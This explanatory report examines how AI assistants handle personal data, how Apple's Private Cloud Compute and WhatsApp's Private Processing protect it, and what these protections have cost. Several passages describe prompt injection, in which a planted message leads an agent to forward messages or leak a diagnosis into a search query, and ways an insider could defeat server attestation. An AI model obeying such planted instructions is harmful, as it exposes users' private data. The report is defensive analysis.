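# Technical protection of personal data in AI services, and whether it pays platform owners in the long run

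## How an AI service can misuse personal data, and what can technically stop it

AI assistants are programs that use language models to answer questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, act for people in other apps. They work better with more information about a person, so they take in a great deal of personal data. Personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person, including what someone types to an assistant and what others can infer from it. The company that runs the assistant could misuse this data, and so could several outsiders. Engineers can limit this misuse without relying on the company's good behaviour alone. Whether they build these protections is mostly up to platform owners, the companies that control the operating system, app or cloud service through which people use AI, such as Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It is harder to determine whether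 platform owners gain commercially from building them.

Two sets of ChatGPT histories that users donated to researchers show how often people share personal data with an assistant. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied 825,000 exchanges from 300 regular users in the United States and Europe, and found personal data in 35% of conversations and in 51% of those about health. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found it in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Both teams used a language model for most of the labelling, and they probably defined personal data differently (counted by exchange, the first team's figure is only 22%). People also tell assistants things that they don't tell each other. One interviewee in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*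 (2026) said, "I don't really tell people my disability; I tell AI my disability."

### Where the text goes

Suppose a woman asks the assistant on her phone to summarise the messages she missed today. A clinic has written that her hepatitis C test is positive, and her sister has written wondering how she caught it. Together, the two messages reveal more than the result alone. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about health questions in general, since the conversation around an illness can reveal its cause. The sister has also not agreed to let the assistant process her message.

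The text starts on the phone, where anyone who can unlock the screen and any app with permission to open messages can read it. If the assistant runs in the cloud, the text then crosses a network. Ordinary web encryption protects it from eavesdroppers on the way, but the server decrypts what it receives. The woman's messaging app may use end-to-end encryption, which only the communicating users' devices can undo, so the service carrying the messages cannot read them. A cloud assistant cannot simply do the same. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a description of the company's own AI servers, explains that a large model needs the request in unencrypted form. Cryptographers have methods for computing on data that no single party can read, but they are slow. The leading one for language models cited in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), needs about five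 minutes per token (a word or part of a word) on a small model, so a hundred-token summary would take more than eight hours.

So the clinic's message is readable in server memory while the model works on it. An employee with administrator rights, or an intruder who has stolen that employee's password, could copy it. The server may belong to a supplier rather than to the company that runs the app, because many apps rent their models. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a breach at the supplier Fireworks AI exposed some of the chats that people had held with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app.

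Copies in logs last longer. A company may keep chats so that users can reread them, or to investigate abuse and measure quality. Google and OpenAI tell users that human reviewers may read some of them, and contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information, as King and colleagues recount. Carelessness can also expose logs to strangers. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the AI service 302.ai left more than 144,000 chat logs in an exposed storage area, although nobody has confirmed that anyone malicious took them. A court or government can also order a company to keep logs or hand them over.

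The company itself can mine the logs for advertising, even if users never explicitly describe themselves. Zaman and Garimella removed every message that a model had flagged as an explicit self-description, then asked the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It also classified half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and such errors can harm people, as accurate profiles can.

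Some of the text also ends up in training data. King and colleagues reviewed the policies of six large American developers in 2025 and concluded that all six appear to train their models on users' chats by default. A model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them, so a stranger who types the woman's name and asks about her health might obtain the result. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, tells users that it trains its models not to repeat personal data from their training text, which implies that models sometimes do.

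The output is the last stage at which personal data can leak. A plain summary on the woman's screen does no harm, but an AI agent, meaning an assistant that can also take actions such as sending mail, can leak her data without the company's involvement. For example, a third party can send her a message that includes an instruction for the assistant to forward the day's messages to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a document, message or web page and an AI system wrongly treats it as an instruction. Attackers can also use older methods. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes an ordinary web flaw that OpenAI fixed on 26 October 2026. When a user opened a shared ChatGPT link, hidden code could run in their logged-in session and send private chats to the attacker. The researchers who found the flaw tried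 it only on their own test accounts.

### Promises and technical guarantees

Companies have usually answered these worries with a promise, such as not logging certain data, but nobody outside the company can check it. Apple's engineers list ways such a promise can fail without anyone lying. An update may add routine logging that happens to capture prompts. A technician tracing a fault may record thousands of requests, and an administrator backing up a failing server may copy user data. Apple has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative, but these are everyday accidents in any data centre.

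A company can also change its promise. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a user's chats only if the user had opted in. Since then, it has trained on them unless the user opts out. King and colleagues found that it keeps chats for five years if the user has not opted out, and for thirty days if the user has.

Outsiders can test whether AI providers keep their promises about data by planting bait in prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos did this in two million prompts to AI services. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so the researchers could trace any use of a key to a particular prompt. The bait revealed breaches at three providers. Moore also found that "zero data retention"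 settings, under which a provider should not routinely store prompts after answering them, had been ignored. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, then removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its connections to particular models. The method detects stored prompts only if someone later uses them, so a provider that kept every prompt but never leaked any would have passed.

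A technical guarantee is a system design that prevents the company from reading the data, or from reading it without leaving evidence that outsiders would notice. For example, the woman's phone might refuse to send the clinic's message to any server that fails to prove it is running published software. To read the message, the company would first have to publish software that lets it do so. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the hardware and on someone inspecting the published software. Outsiders can at least examine those assumptions, which they cannot do with a company's intentions.

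### Five families of protection

On-device processing means running the AI model on the user's own phone or computer, so the data does not leave it. If the phone can write the summary itself, the clinic's message never reaches the company's servers, logs or training data, and an intruder would have to break into phones one at a time. Whoever can unlock the phone can still read the message, and a planted instruction works on a local model too. The main limit is that the largest models do not fit on a phone. Federated learning applies the same idea to training. The company trains a shared model by collecting model updates from many devices instead of the data on them, though those updates can still hold traces of the text.

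For requests that have to leave the phone, engineers can build a sealed server around a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from everyone, including the machine's operator. Before the woman's phone sends data, it checks the server's software through remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what is running. Without this check, the phone might send her message to a program that passes it on to an insurer. A transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no deletions, records every software version the servers may run, so researchers know what to inspect. Many designs add stateless processing, which means the server keeps none of the request's data after returning the answer. Together, these measures protect the text in server memory and keep it out of logs, so employees and most intruders cannot read it and there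 is little data for a court to demand. They do not protect against prompt injection or a stolen phone. Allen and colleagues add that current designs do not aim to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine, and that users must trust the chip maker.

Differential privacy protects training data by setting a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation, such as a trained model, can depend on any one person's data. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise. The limit is set by a number called epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. With a small epsilon, a model trained on the woman's messages would behave almost as if it had never seen them, and a stranger would have little chance of extracting her test result. Differential privacy can't protect her live request, because a summary with noise in the test result would be useless. It also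 doesn't stop the company from reading the data it collected for training. And because the guarantee applies to each person's own data, it does not fully cover a fact about the woman that also appears in her sister's messages.

Data minimisation means collecting, showing and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. The assistant could send only today's messages from the inbox, and the company could delete them after answering, leaving no log for an intruder to steal. The text is still as exposed as before during the request, and unless the server also offers attestation, the woman has to trust that the company deletes it. Stripping names from the chats that a company keeps is a weaker form of minimisation, and Zaman and Garimella's guessing experiment suggests how much personal information remains.

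The remaining family is access control, in which software or hardware enforces rules about which people and programs may read which data. These rules determine which apps on the phone can open the clinic's message and which employees at the company can open a log. They can also limit the harm from prompt injection. If the agent needs the woman's approval to send mail, a planted instruction cannot make it send her result to a stranger without her noticing. The rules don't restrain the company, because it writes them. They also fail against anyone who abuses a permission or steals one. Apple's engineers consider emergency access for administrators exceptionally difficult to limit while it is in use.

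### Whether protection pays

Computing power may be the smallest cost of protecting personal data. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown from running a model in a trusted execution environment on Nvidia chips at under 7% for a small model and near zero for a larger one. Engineering can cost far more. Apple, for example, designed its own server hardware and operating system to provide this protection. A company that trains on chats or sells advertising also gives up valuable uses of the data for as long as the protection lasts.

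Protecting personal data is supposed to earn platform owners trust, loyalty and fewer losses from breaches and lawsuits, but these returns come later, if at all. In *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, Acquisti (2024) complains that economists have mostly studied the costs of privacy protection. One of his examples is a study of HIV patients who refused to let clinics trace them through electronic records. The study's title presents this as a cost of privacy, but Acquisti attributes it to too little privacy, because patients withhold their data when they can't trust how others will use it and would be more likely to share it if they could. An AI assistant that improves as it learns about its users would also benefit if that trust made them more willing to share their data.

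The ChatGPT histories are some evidence against that prediction of what people would do. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the share of participants who disclosed something personal rose from 60–70% in the early period to over 90%, even though the service trained on chats by default. If people open up anyway, extra protection may bring the platform owner little additional data. But these were committed users who had agreed to give their chats to researchers, so the trend can't be used to draw conclusions about people who stayed away.

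Only systems in actual use can settle the matter, and each of them raises the same four questions:

1. Who could have misused the data?
2. What stops them: a promise, a rule that the company could change, or a design that would resist the company itself?
3. How did anyone test that, and did the tester have a reason to find fault?
4. What has the protection cost the platform owner, and what has it returned so far?

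## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: on the phone first, then on servers that keep nothing

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features Apple introduced for the iPhone, iPad and Mac in 2024, uses a small model on the device for the tasks it can handle and larger models on sealed servers for the rest. The server system, called Private Cloud Compute, is meant to keep user data from Apple's staff, from intruders who steal a staff member's password and from anyone who tampers with the machines. Since June 2026 it has also had to keep user data from Google, which hosts part of the system.

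### What leaves the device

Software on the device decides where each request goes, and it does not tell the user. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered that software to see what it does. On macOS 15.4, proofreading, rewriting and image generation stayed on the Mac. Summarising a text, turning it into a table or drafting a quick reply to an email went to a server. If summaries of text messages work the same way, the woman who asks what she missed today sends the clinic's message off her phone. No setting restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. (The researchers also write that every email goes to a server once someone turns Apple Intelligence on, but their own table lists the automatic summaries in the inbox as local.)

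Apple added a further destination in June 2026. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes three tiers that run from the device to Google Cloud, Google's server rental business. The rebuilt Siri, Apple's voice assistant, uses a model with 1.2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Apple built on Google's Gemini technology. Saleem, writing for the technology site Wccftech, adds that software on the phone first collects the data a request needs and then sends only a prompt made from it. This data minimisation keeps the rest of the inbox on the phone. But a prompt asking for a summary of the clinic's message still has to include what the clinic wrote.

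### One request, step by step

Before the phone can send anything, it has to show Apple that it is an eligible device. Apple then issues it with tokens, using blind signatures, a technique for signing something without seeing it. Apple can later recognise a token as valid but cannot tell which phone it belongs to. From there, the accounts of Apple and of Dittmar and colleagues give this sequence:

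1. **The phone asks for servers.** A load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, offers a small group of machines that are likely to be free. It knows which model the request needs, but not who is asking.
2. **Each machine presents an attestation.** A security chip in the machine signs a list of measurements of the software it is running. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the software at all. Apple certified the chip's key when it installed the machine, so the phone can tell a real server from an imitation.
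3. **The phone checks the transparency log.** If the measurements do not match a software release in the public log, the phone refuses to use that machine.
4. **The phone encrypts the request.** Only the machines that passed the check have keys to decrypt it. The load balancer and the other equipment along the way have none.
5. **The request travels through a relay run by another company.** The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, while Apple receives the request without the address. A gateway checks that the phone has attached a valid token.
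6. **A server answers and deletes.** It decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back the encrypted answer and discards the data.

The log check is the step that constrains Apple itself. A log entry is only a fingerprint of the software, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind it, so a spying version could in principle run for weeks before any outsider could examine it. The design ensures that this kind of abuse leaves permanent evidence, but does not prevent it. Apple also writes the phone's half of the system and could release an update that skips the check. Researchers can at least inspect that half, as Dittmar and colleagues did.

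### What the five requirements forbid

Apple engineers wrote down five requirements for the system, and each one rules out something that ordinary data centres do.

Apple's version of stateless processing, which it calls *stateless computation*, rules out keeping a request even to trace a fault. Bugs could still leave data behind, so each machine encrypts its disk with a random key that it loses on every restart, and it periodically recycles the memory that handled user data. The rule seems to have loosened slightly as Siri has become more conversational. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms and documents, recorded a new table of contents for Apple's security guide that lists an agent that holds conversations over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state". An assistant needs something like this to remember the previous question, but it means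 some data can outlive a single answer.

Apple's rule of *enforceable guarantees* is that no privacy claim may depend on a component Apple cannot fully constrain. Load balancers in many data centres decrypt traffic, but the one in Private Cloud Compute never has the keys. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed for that machine, and it cannot load or generate new code while running.

*No privileged runtime access* removes the tools that administrators usually rely on. The servers have no debugger and no remote shell, which would let someone log in from elsewhere and type commands. They also lack a general-purpose log, so only measurements that Apple specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine. An engineer trying to end an outage therefore cannot look at the failing requests. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a security company's review of the 2024 announcement, notes that Apple can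 monitor its servers less closely as a result, which may make them less reliable.

Apple's *non-targetability* requirement forbids any arrangement that would let someone steer a chosen person's requests to a chosen machine. An intruder who secretly took over one server to get the woman's test result would see only a small, random share of strangers' requests, because the tokens and the relay hide which request is hers and her phone encrypts it for only a few machines in the fleet. To be fairly sure of catching hers, the intruder would have to take over much of the fleet, and an attack of that size is hard to hide. Apple also tries to stop anyone from planting altered hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, fits a switch that detects tampering, and checks the machine again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process.

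Finally, *verifiable transparency* requires Apple to publish every version of the software that handles real requests, in a form that lets researchers confirm that it matches the fingerprint in the log. Without this, users would have to take Apple's word that it meets the other four requirements.

### The extension to Google's data centres

For its first two years, the system ran only on servers that Apple had built around its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, announced that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and requests that require Siri to use other apps, would run on Google Cloud. According to Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), these machines combine NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, which perform the model's calculations, with Intel processors that run confidential virtual machines, a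 kind of trusted execution environment. Google's Titan chip checks that each machine starts up with the right software.

Any large customer can rent much of this hardware, and Apple does not consider it enough. Ivan Krstić, who leads Apple's security engineering, made that argument at an industry conference, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). He presented a scale for cloud AI that runs from level 0, where a company relies on its policies, to level 3, which adds defences against tampered hardware and against side channels, which are leaks through clues such as timing. Apple's place on the scale is not evidence of quality, because the scale is its own, but the additions behind that placement are specific.

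Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet, and nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. A machine that somebody slipped into the data centre would not be on it. InfoQ (2026), a publication for software developers, sees the ledger as a sign of distrust, because Apple tracks the components itself when it could have relied on Google's attestation.

Apple's other addition is to require attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data. A root of trust is the hardware on which a chain of attestations depends, so whoever controls it can falsely vouch for software. If Titan were the only one, someone who stole the right key from Google could make a server that spies on users pass attestation. With a second root required, the thief would also have to defeat another company's hardware. Apple also applies its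 rules on published software and administrator access to Google's host software, the layer beneath the virtual machine, which cloud customers ordinarily have to trust without verification.

Converge Digest's conclusion that the move "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud" is fair for software, because Apple still approves every program and phones reject anything else, but it is too strong for hardware. Users already had to trust Apple's chips and Apple's handling of them. When a request goes to Google Cloud, they must also trust that Intel's, NVIDIA's and Google's chips have no serious flaws, that Apple's ledger is accurate, and that Google controls who can touch the machines. Allen and colleagues' warning that such hardware is not designed to withstand physical attack now applies to machines in Google's buildings.

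Still, Apple did not have sole custody of the machines before. In a 2026 audit, the accounting firm EY names three companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, that already provided physical security for Private Cloud Compute servers at shared sites. Those companies, however, looked after sealed machines that Apple had designed.

Apple also said in June that the Google Cloud servers would get the full protections gradually during a summer preview. People who tried the new features early had less protection than the design describes.

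Users first learned of Google's role in July, from a permission request on their screens. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (9to5Mac, 2026) reports that the request appeared when people generated shapes in Apple's iWork office apps on iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system, and in the drawing app Freeform on the test version of iOS 27. *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features* (Chawake, 2026) adds that users could accept once or always allow it. The two accounts disagree about what the permission covers. 9to5Mac links it to the extended Private Cloud Compute, while Chawake writes that it has nothing to do with that system or with the new Siri. If Chawake is right, those prompts go to Google Cloud without the log, the ledger and the other protections. Ordinary users are unlikely to be able to tell from the notice which account is correct,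 since two specialist reporters read it in opposite ways.

### How outsiders have tested it

Trail of Bits had only Apple's announcement to go on in June 2024. Its reviewers called the design exceptional, but they had several objections:

- Apple owns the attestation keys, so attestation gives users only a limited guarantee against Apple.
- Apple's graphics chips had seen less testing in AI work than NVIDIA's. Its M2 chips were still open to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that lets one program overhear the output of another program's language model on the same chip.
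- Apple had not ruled out training models inside the system. A model retains traces of its training data, so a server that trained on requests could not be stateless.

Later events have changed how much these objections matter. On Google Cloud, other companies' hardware must also attest to sensitive components, and the graphics chips are NVIDIA's. The objection about keys is weaker as a result, but it still applies because Apple still decides which software is approved.

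The reviewers also doubted how much Apple would let outsiders see. Apple responded later in 2024 with *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced a research environment that lets anyone with a recent Mac download the published server software, run it in a virtual machine, change it and watch what it does. Apple also released the source code for some security-critical parts and offered rewards for finding flaws. The largest, $1 million, is for remotely running code of the attacker's choice with any permissions. Reading a user's request from outside the protected servers earns up to $250,000, or up to $150,000 if the attacker needs to be able to interfere with network traffic near the servers.

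This openness is limited because Apple publishes most of the software only in compiled form, which is slow and difficult to read. Dittmar and colleagues add that researchers cannot rebuild the software from source code to confirm that it matches the compiled version.

Their own study is the most thorough independent test of the live service so far, although they did it before the move to Google Cloud. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol. They also found no sign that the server's answers depended on earlier requests, which is consistent with a server that keeps nothing. But the tokens did not behave as documented. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times. The servers did not check that a phone's tokens belonged together, and they skipped a signature check that is in the published source code. These lapses mostly help people who want to use Apple's servers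 for free.

The researchers also found that each one-time token comes with a value that ties it to a longer-lasting token on the same device. Whoever controlled the server that processes requests could use this value to work out that two requests came from the same person, though not who that person was. But a linked series of requests from the woman with the hepatitis result might well contain her name. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

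The flaw that earned $150,000, CVE-2026-20685, was more serious. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, gives the account of its finder, Drinor Selmanaj, who works with the company. When a server starts up, one of its first programs downloads and unpacks the rest of the software. That program did not check where the unpacked files would end up, so an attacker who could supply a doctored package could place files almost anywhere on the machine with full administrator rights. Selmanaj used this to redirect the server's telemetry, the routine measurements it reports about its work, to an outside computer. A function that should have checked the configuration was empty in the source code Apple had published.

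The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), states that an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to "leak sensitive information". It lists all versions before 5E290.3 as affected. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) is the most specific source on what that information was, but it is a machine-written summary and deserves caution. It indicates that the redirected data included the length of requests and answers, counted in tokens, and the time they took, but not the prompts and answers themselves. If that is right, an attacker could have learned that somebody sent a long request at noon, but not what it said.

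Attestation did not protect against this flaw, because it was in the software that Apple had published, so phones would have accepted the affected servers as genuine. Publication did help, because Selmanaj found the flaw in Apple's research environment and not by breaking into a live server. If a company keeps its server software private, only its own staff or an intruder could find such a flaw.

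The formal audit covers only provisioning, the process by which Apple checks new servers and gives them certificates. EY examined the year to 30 April 2026 for a SOC 3 report, a public statement by an accountant on whether a company's controls work, and concluded that Apple's provisioning controls were effective. People from three separate Apple teams have to take part before a server can receive a certificate, and each server has to pass five checks. EY gives no opinion on the AI service or on security at the three outside companies' sites, and the audit period ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

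### What it has cost and returned

Much of what outsiders know about the cost comes from a March 2026 article in The Information, a technology news outlet, which relied on unnamed sources. According to MacRumors' summary, *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers*, Apple was using about 10% of Private Cloud Compute's capacity on average, and some of the servers it had built were still in warehouses. 9to5Mac's *Some Apple AI servers are reportedly sitting unused on warehouse shelves*, drawing on the same article, attributes this to people using the first Apple Intelligence features less than Apple had expected. No one has shown that Private Cloud Compute caused the low use, but its strong privacy evidently did not attract people to features they had little use for.

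The servers were also too weak for what Apple wanted to do next. Their chips, reportedly modified M2 Ultras, came from a line designed for consumer devices and could not run the largest models well, so Apple needed Google's servers even though it had too many of its own. Some of this weakness follows from the privacy design, because Apple used its own chips partly for the iPhone security hardware they carry, which no NVIDIA server offered. The article also reported that Private Cloud Compute takes longer to update than other servers, which is plausible because engineers cannot log in to a running machine and every new version has to enter a public log.

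Privacy concerns may also have delayed Apple's use of the alternative, Google's cloud. According to the same unnamed sources, Apple barred its AI engineers from it for years, and its software chief, Craig Federighi, repeatedly vetoed its use. Apple began using Google's cloud for AI only after Google changed its security systems in 2023.

Apple has also given up data that its competitors would train on, because it deletes users' requests. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's server model between December 2025 and March 2026, it did worse than most competitors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led it by 16.7% to 22.8%, depending on how the researchers posed the questions. Nobody has shown how much of that gap comes from the missing data. Apple's weaker hardware and its reluctance to spend on cloud infrastructure are at least as likely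 to explain it.

In January 2026 Apple decided to build its next models on Gemini. The joint statement from Google (2026) and Apple describes a multi-year collaboration but gives no price. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025, citing unnamed people, that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Even if that figure is correct, Apple would mainly be paying for a better model, and would owe the money whether or not it protected anyone's data. Privacy adds the cost of making Google's servers meet Apple's five requirements, for which there is no public estimate.

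The returns are even harder to find. Apple does not charge users for Private Cloud Compute, so any income must be indirect, for instance from people who buy a newer device to get Apple Intelligence, which on the iPhone requires a 15 Pro or later. With iOS 27, Apple also opened the system to other companies' apps. Users of the meeting assistant Hedy AI can now choose it for processing, according to a company announcement reported in Scott's *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Private Cloud Compute To Its Meeting Assistant* (2026). Developers with fewer than two million downloads pay nothing, according to AI Pick's *Private Cloud Computeとは* (2026), a Japanese guide for app makers. Opening the system could put idle servers to use and give developers a reason to favour Apple's platform, but it started only in September 2026. Some of the benefit may also go to Google, a competitor. Patil and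 Lagar-Cavilla write that the advances Google made while working with Apple will benefit all Google Cloud customers.

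## WhatsApp's Private Processing: AI features on messages that Meta is meant not to see

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. A language model needs access to messages to summarise them, and the larger models run on servers. Meta decided to build servers designed so that it cannot see the messages they process, rather than keep AI out of private chats or offer only what a phone can run. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced the system, which was first used to summarise unread messages and suggest how to word a message.

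Meta's aims are close to Apple's, and three of them (enforceable guarantees, non-targetability and verifiable transparency) have the same names. But Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it has more reason than Apple to want the text of messages. Unlike Apple, it also built its system from AMD and NVIDIA chips that other data centres can buy. Its engineers list three groups who might try to read the messages: Meta's own staff or someone using their accounts, suppliers with access to parts of the system, and other WhatsApp users.

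### From the phone to the model and back

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the route a request takes. Suppose the woman with the hepatitis C result asks WhatsApp to summarise the unread messages from her clinic and her sister. Meta must check that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user who is not flooding the service, but it is not supposed to learn which user. Her phone therefore collects anonymous credentials while she is logged in and later uses them without giving her name.

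*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full report of an audit by Trail of Bits, sets out a simplified version of the mathematics, which uses points on an elliptic curve. Two points can be added, and a point can be multiplied by a whole number, but today's computers have no practical way to reverse the multiplication. Meta keeps a secret number *k* and publishes the point *Y* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed, public point.

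1. The phone picks a random string *x* and converts it into a point *H(x)*. It also picks a random number *r* and sends Meta the sum *H(x)* + *rG*. The random part hides *x*.
2. Meta multiplies what it received by *k* and returns the result, which equals *kH(x)* + *rY*.
3. The phone knows *r* and *Y*, so it subtracts *rY* and keeps *kH(x)*.
4. To spend the credential, the phone sends *x* and a cryptographic fingerprint of *x* and *kH(x)* together. Meta works out *kH(x)* for itself and accepts the request if the fingerprint matches.

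Only someone whom Meta has helped could know *kH(x)*, so the credential is valid. But Meta cannot tell whose credential it is, because it never saw *x* when it issued the credential. A phone may use one credential for several requests, so Meta can probably link those requests to each other, as Apple could with its tokens.

The phone's internet address would still identify the woman, so WhatsApp hides it as Apple does, with a relay run by another company. Meta uses Fastly, which delivers web traffic for other companies, and a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The phone wraps the request in two layers of encryption, neither of which Fastly can open, and Fastly passes it on without the address. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer, checks the credential and picks a server, but it cannot open the inner layer, which holds the messages. The arrangement works only while Fastly and Meta do not compare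 records, and only a contract prevents them from doing so.

The server is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and many can share one physical server. In a confidential one, the processor blocks the rest of the physical server from accessing its memory. For every connection, the virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, and AMD's security processor signs an attestation covering the keys, the software and a random number the phone has just sent. The WhatsApp app checks the attestation against a transparency log held by Cloudflare, a separate company, much as an iPhone does with Apple's log. If anything doesn't match, the phone sends no messages.

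The first machine passes the text through similar attested connections to machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which run the language model. The servers send the encrypted summary back to the phone and keep nothing. If the woman asks a follow-up question, her phone sends the whole conversation again. Meta has also turned off the cache that would let a server reuse its earlier work on the same text, so each follow-up probably takes more computing than it would on an ordinary service.

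Users can check some of this themselves through reports that WhatsApp produces on the phone, which list what it sent to Private Processing, what came back and which attested machines handled it. The reports are off by default.

### How the chips keep Meta out, and where they do not

The company that runs an ordinary virtual machine can read its memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among its virtual machines. On Meta's AMD processors, the security processor creates a separate encryption key for each confidential virtual machine. The hardware encrypts whatever the machine writes to the memory chips and decrypts it only when it returns to the processor. An administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext, and the hypervisor has no access to the key. The processor also keeps a table of which machine each block of memory belongs to, which stops the hypervisor from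 restoring an old copy of a block or swapping one block for another.

Text travels from the processor to the GPU through an encrypted channel, and a GPU in confidential mode closes its debugging ports. But the GPU's own memory is not encrypted. Meta acknowledges that somebody with access to the hardware might tap this memory, or read what remains in it after a restart. In its defence, Meta says the memory sits in the same package as the GPU, runs very fast and locks when the card resets.

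The link between GPUs is more exposed. A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which exchange data over a connection called NVLink. On the H100 generation, that traffic is also unencrypted. Meta writes that the link is very fast and that no one currently sells equipment to tap it. That may be true, but such equipment could become available later. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the link. Google's servers for Apple already use them, while Meta was still evaluating them in October 2026.

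Network routing leaves another gap. The 2025 announcement described only the route through Fastly, but the current design lets some features send encrypted traffic straight to the chosen server once the connection is set up. Meta may then see the user's IP address, though it cannot read the messages. Meta relies on random selection among a minimum number of servers to stop anyone from steering a particular user to a particular machine.

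Web searches also leave the sealed system. If a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity and limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters, but 100 characters is still enough for a name and a diagnosis. Users can see the exact queries and turn web search off.

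This exception matters for prompt injection. Meta's engineers argue that a planted instruction cannot expose data because features built on Private Processing share nothing with anyone else, but they also cite prompt injection as a reason for the limit on queries. In a feature that combined chats with web search, a stranger's message might cause the model to put the clinic's result into a query. Meta and a search company would then receive the result, though the stranger would not, and they could not tell from the query whose it was unless the model included her name.

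Meta needs to know when its servers fail. It has removed remote logins, as Apple has, but it lets the servers send out performance counts, some diagnostics, and log lines that match a list of approved patterns. The filter is part of the attested software, so Meta cannot loosen it without publishing a new version, but someone still has to judge correctly which log lines are harmless.

### What the auditors found

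Meta hired Trail of Bits to test the system before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to working machines. They treated Meta's own engineers as possible attackers. They came back in April and May to check the repairs. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the 28 findings with their severity, and Hess and colleagues record what Meta did about them:

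| State after the repairs | High | Medium | Low | Informational | All findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The auditors found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or that the servers kept any afterwards, but they did find several ways a determined insider could have changed that.

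The most instructive flaw was that the attestations did not, at the time, include a random number from the phone, so nothing showed that an attestation was new. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one sealed machine once could copy its key and attestation, then present them from an ordinary computer indefinitely. WhatsApp would have taken that computer for a sealed server and sent it people's messages.

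A related flaw made the break-in easier. WhatsApp accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD chip, whoever owned it. A dishonest engineer could have bought a server, run Meta's real software on it and attacked it at home, with no guards or time limit. The engineer might not even have needed to do that, because keys from compromised AMD processors were already available online. The engineer would then have had to divert WhatsApp's traffic to the false server, which is difficult for an outsider but not for someone who configures Meta's network.

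Meta fully fixed the freshness problem by adding the phone's random number, but only partly fixed the ownership problem. It now records the identity of every approved chip in Cloudflare's log, so an impostor chip would leave a trace. But outsiders cannot verify that the listed chips are in Meta's buildings or that nobody has tampered with them. Meta plans a stronger check in a later design.

Three medium-severity findings concerned ways to single out users. In the mathematics above, everyone is supposed to use the same public point *Y*. But phones fetched *Y* from Meta, so Meta could have given the woman a different one and recognised her credential when she used it. It could also have returned a wrong answer in step 2 to her alone and identified her when her credential failed. Or it could have given her a different encryption key for the relay. Meta could then have sent her requests to an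 already compromised machine. Phones now get these keys from Fastly, which is supposed to give everyone the same ones, and they require a mathematical proof that Meta used the right *k*.

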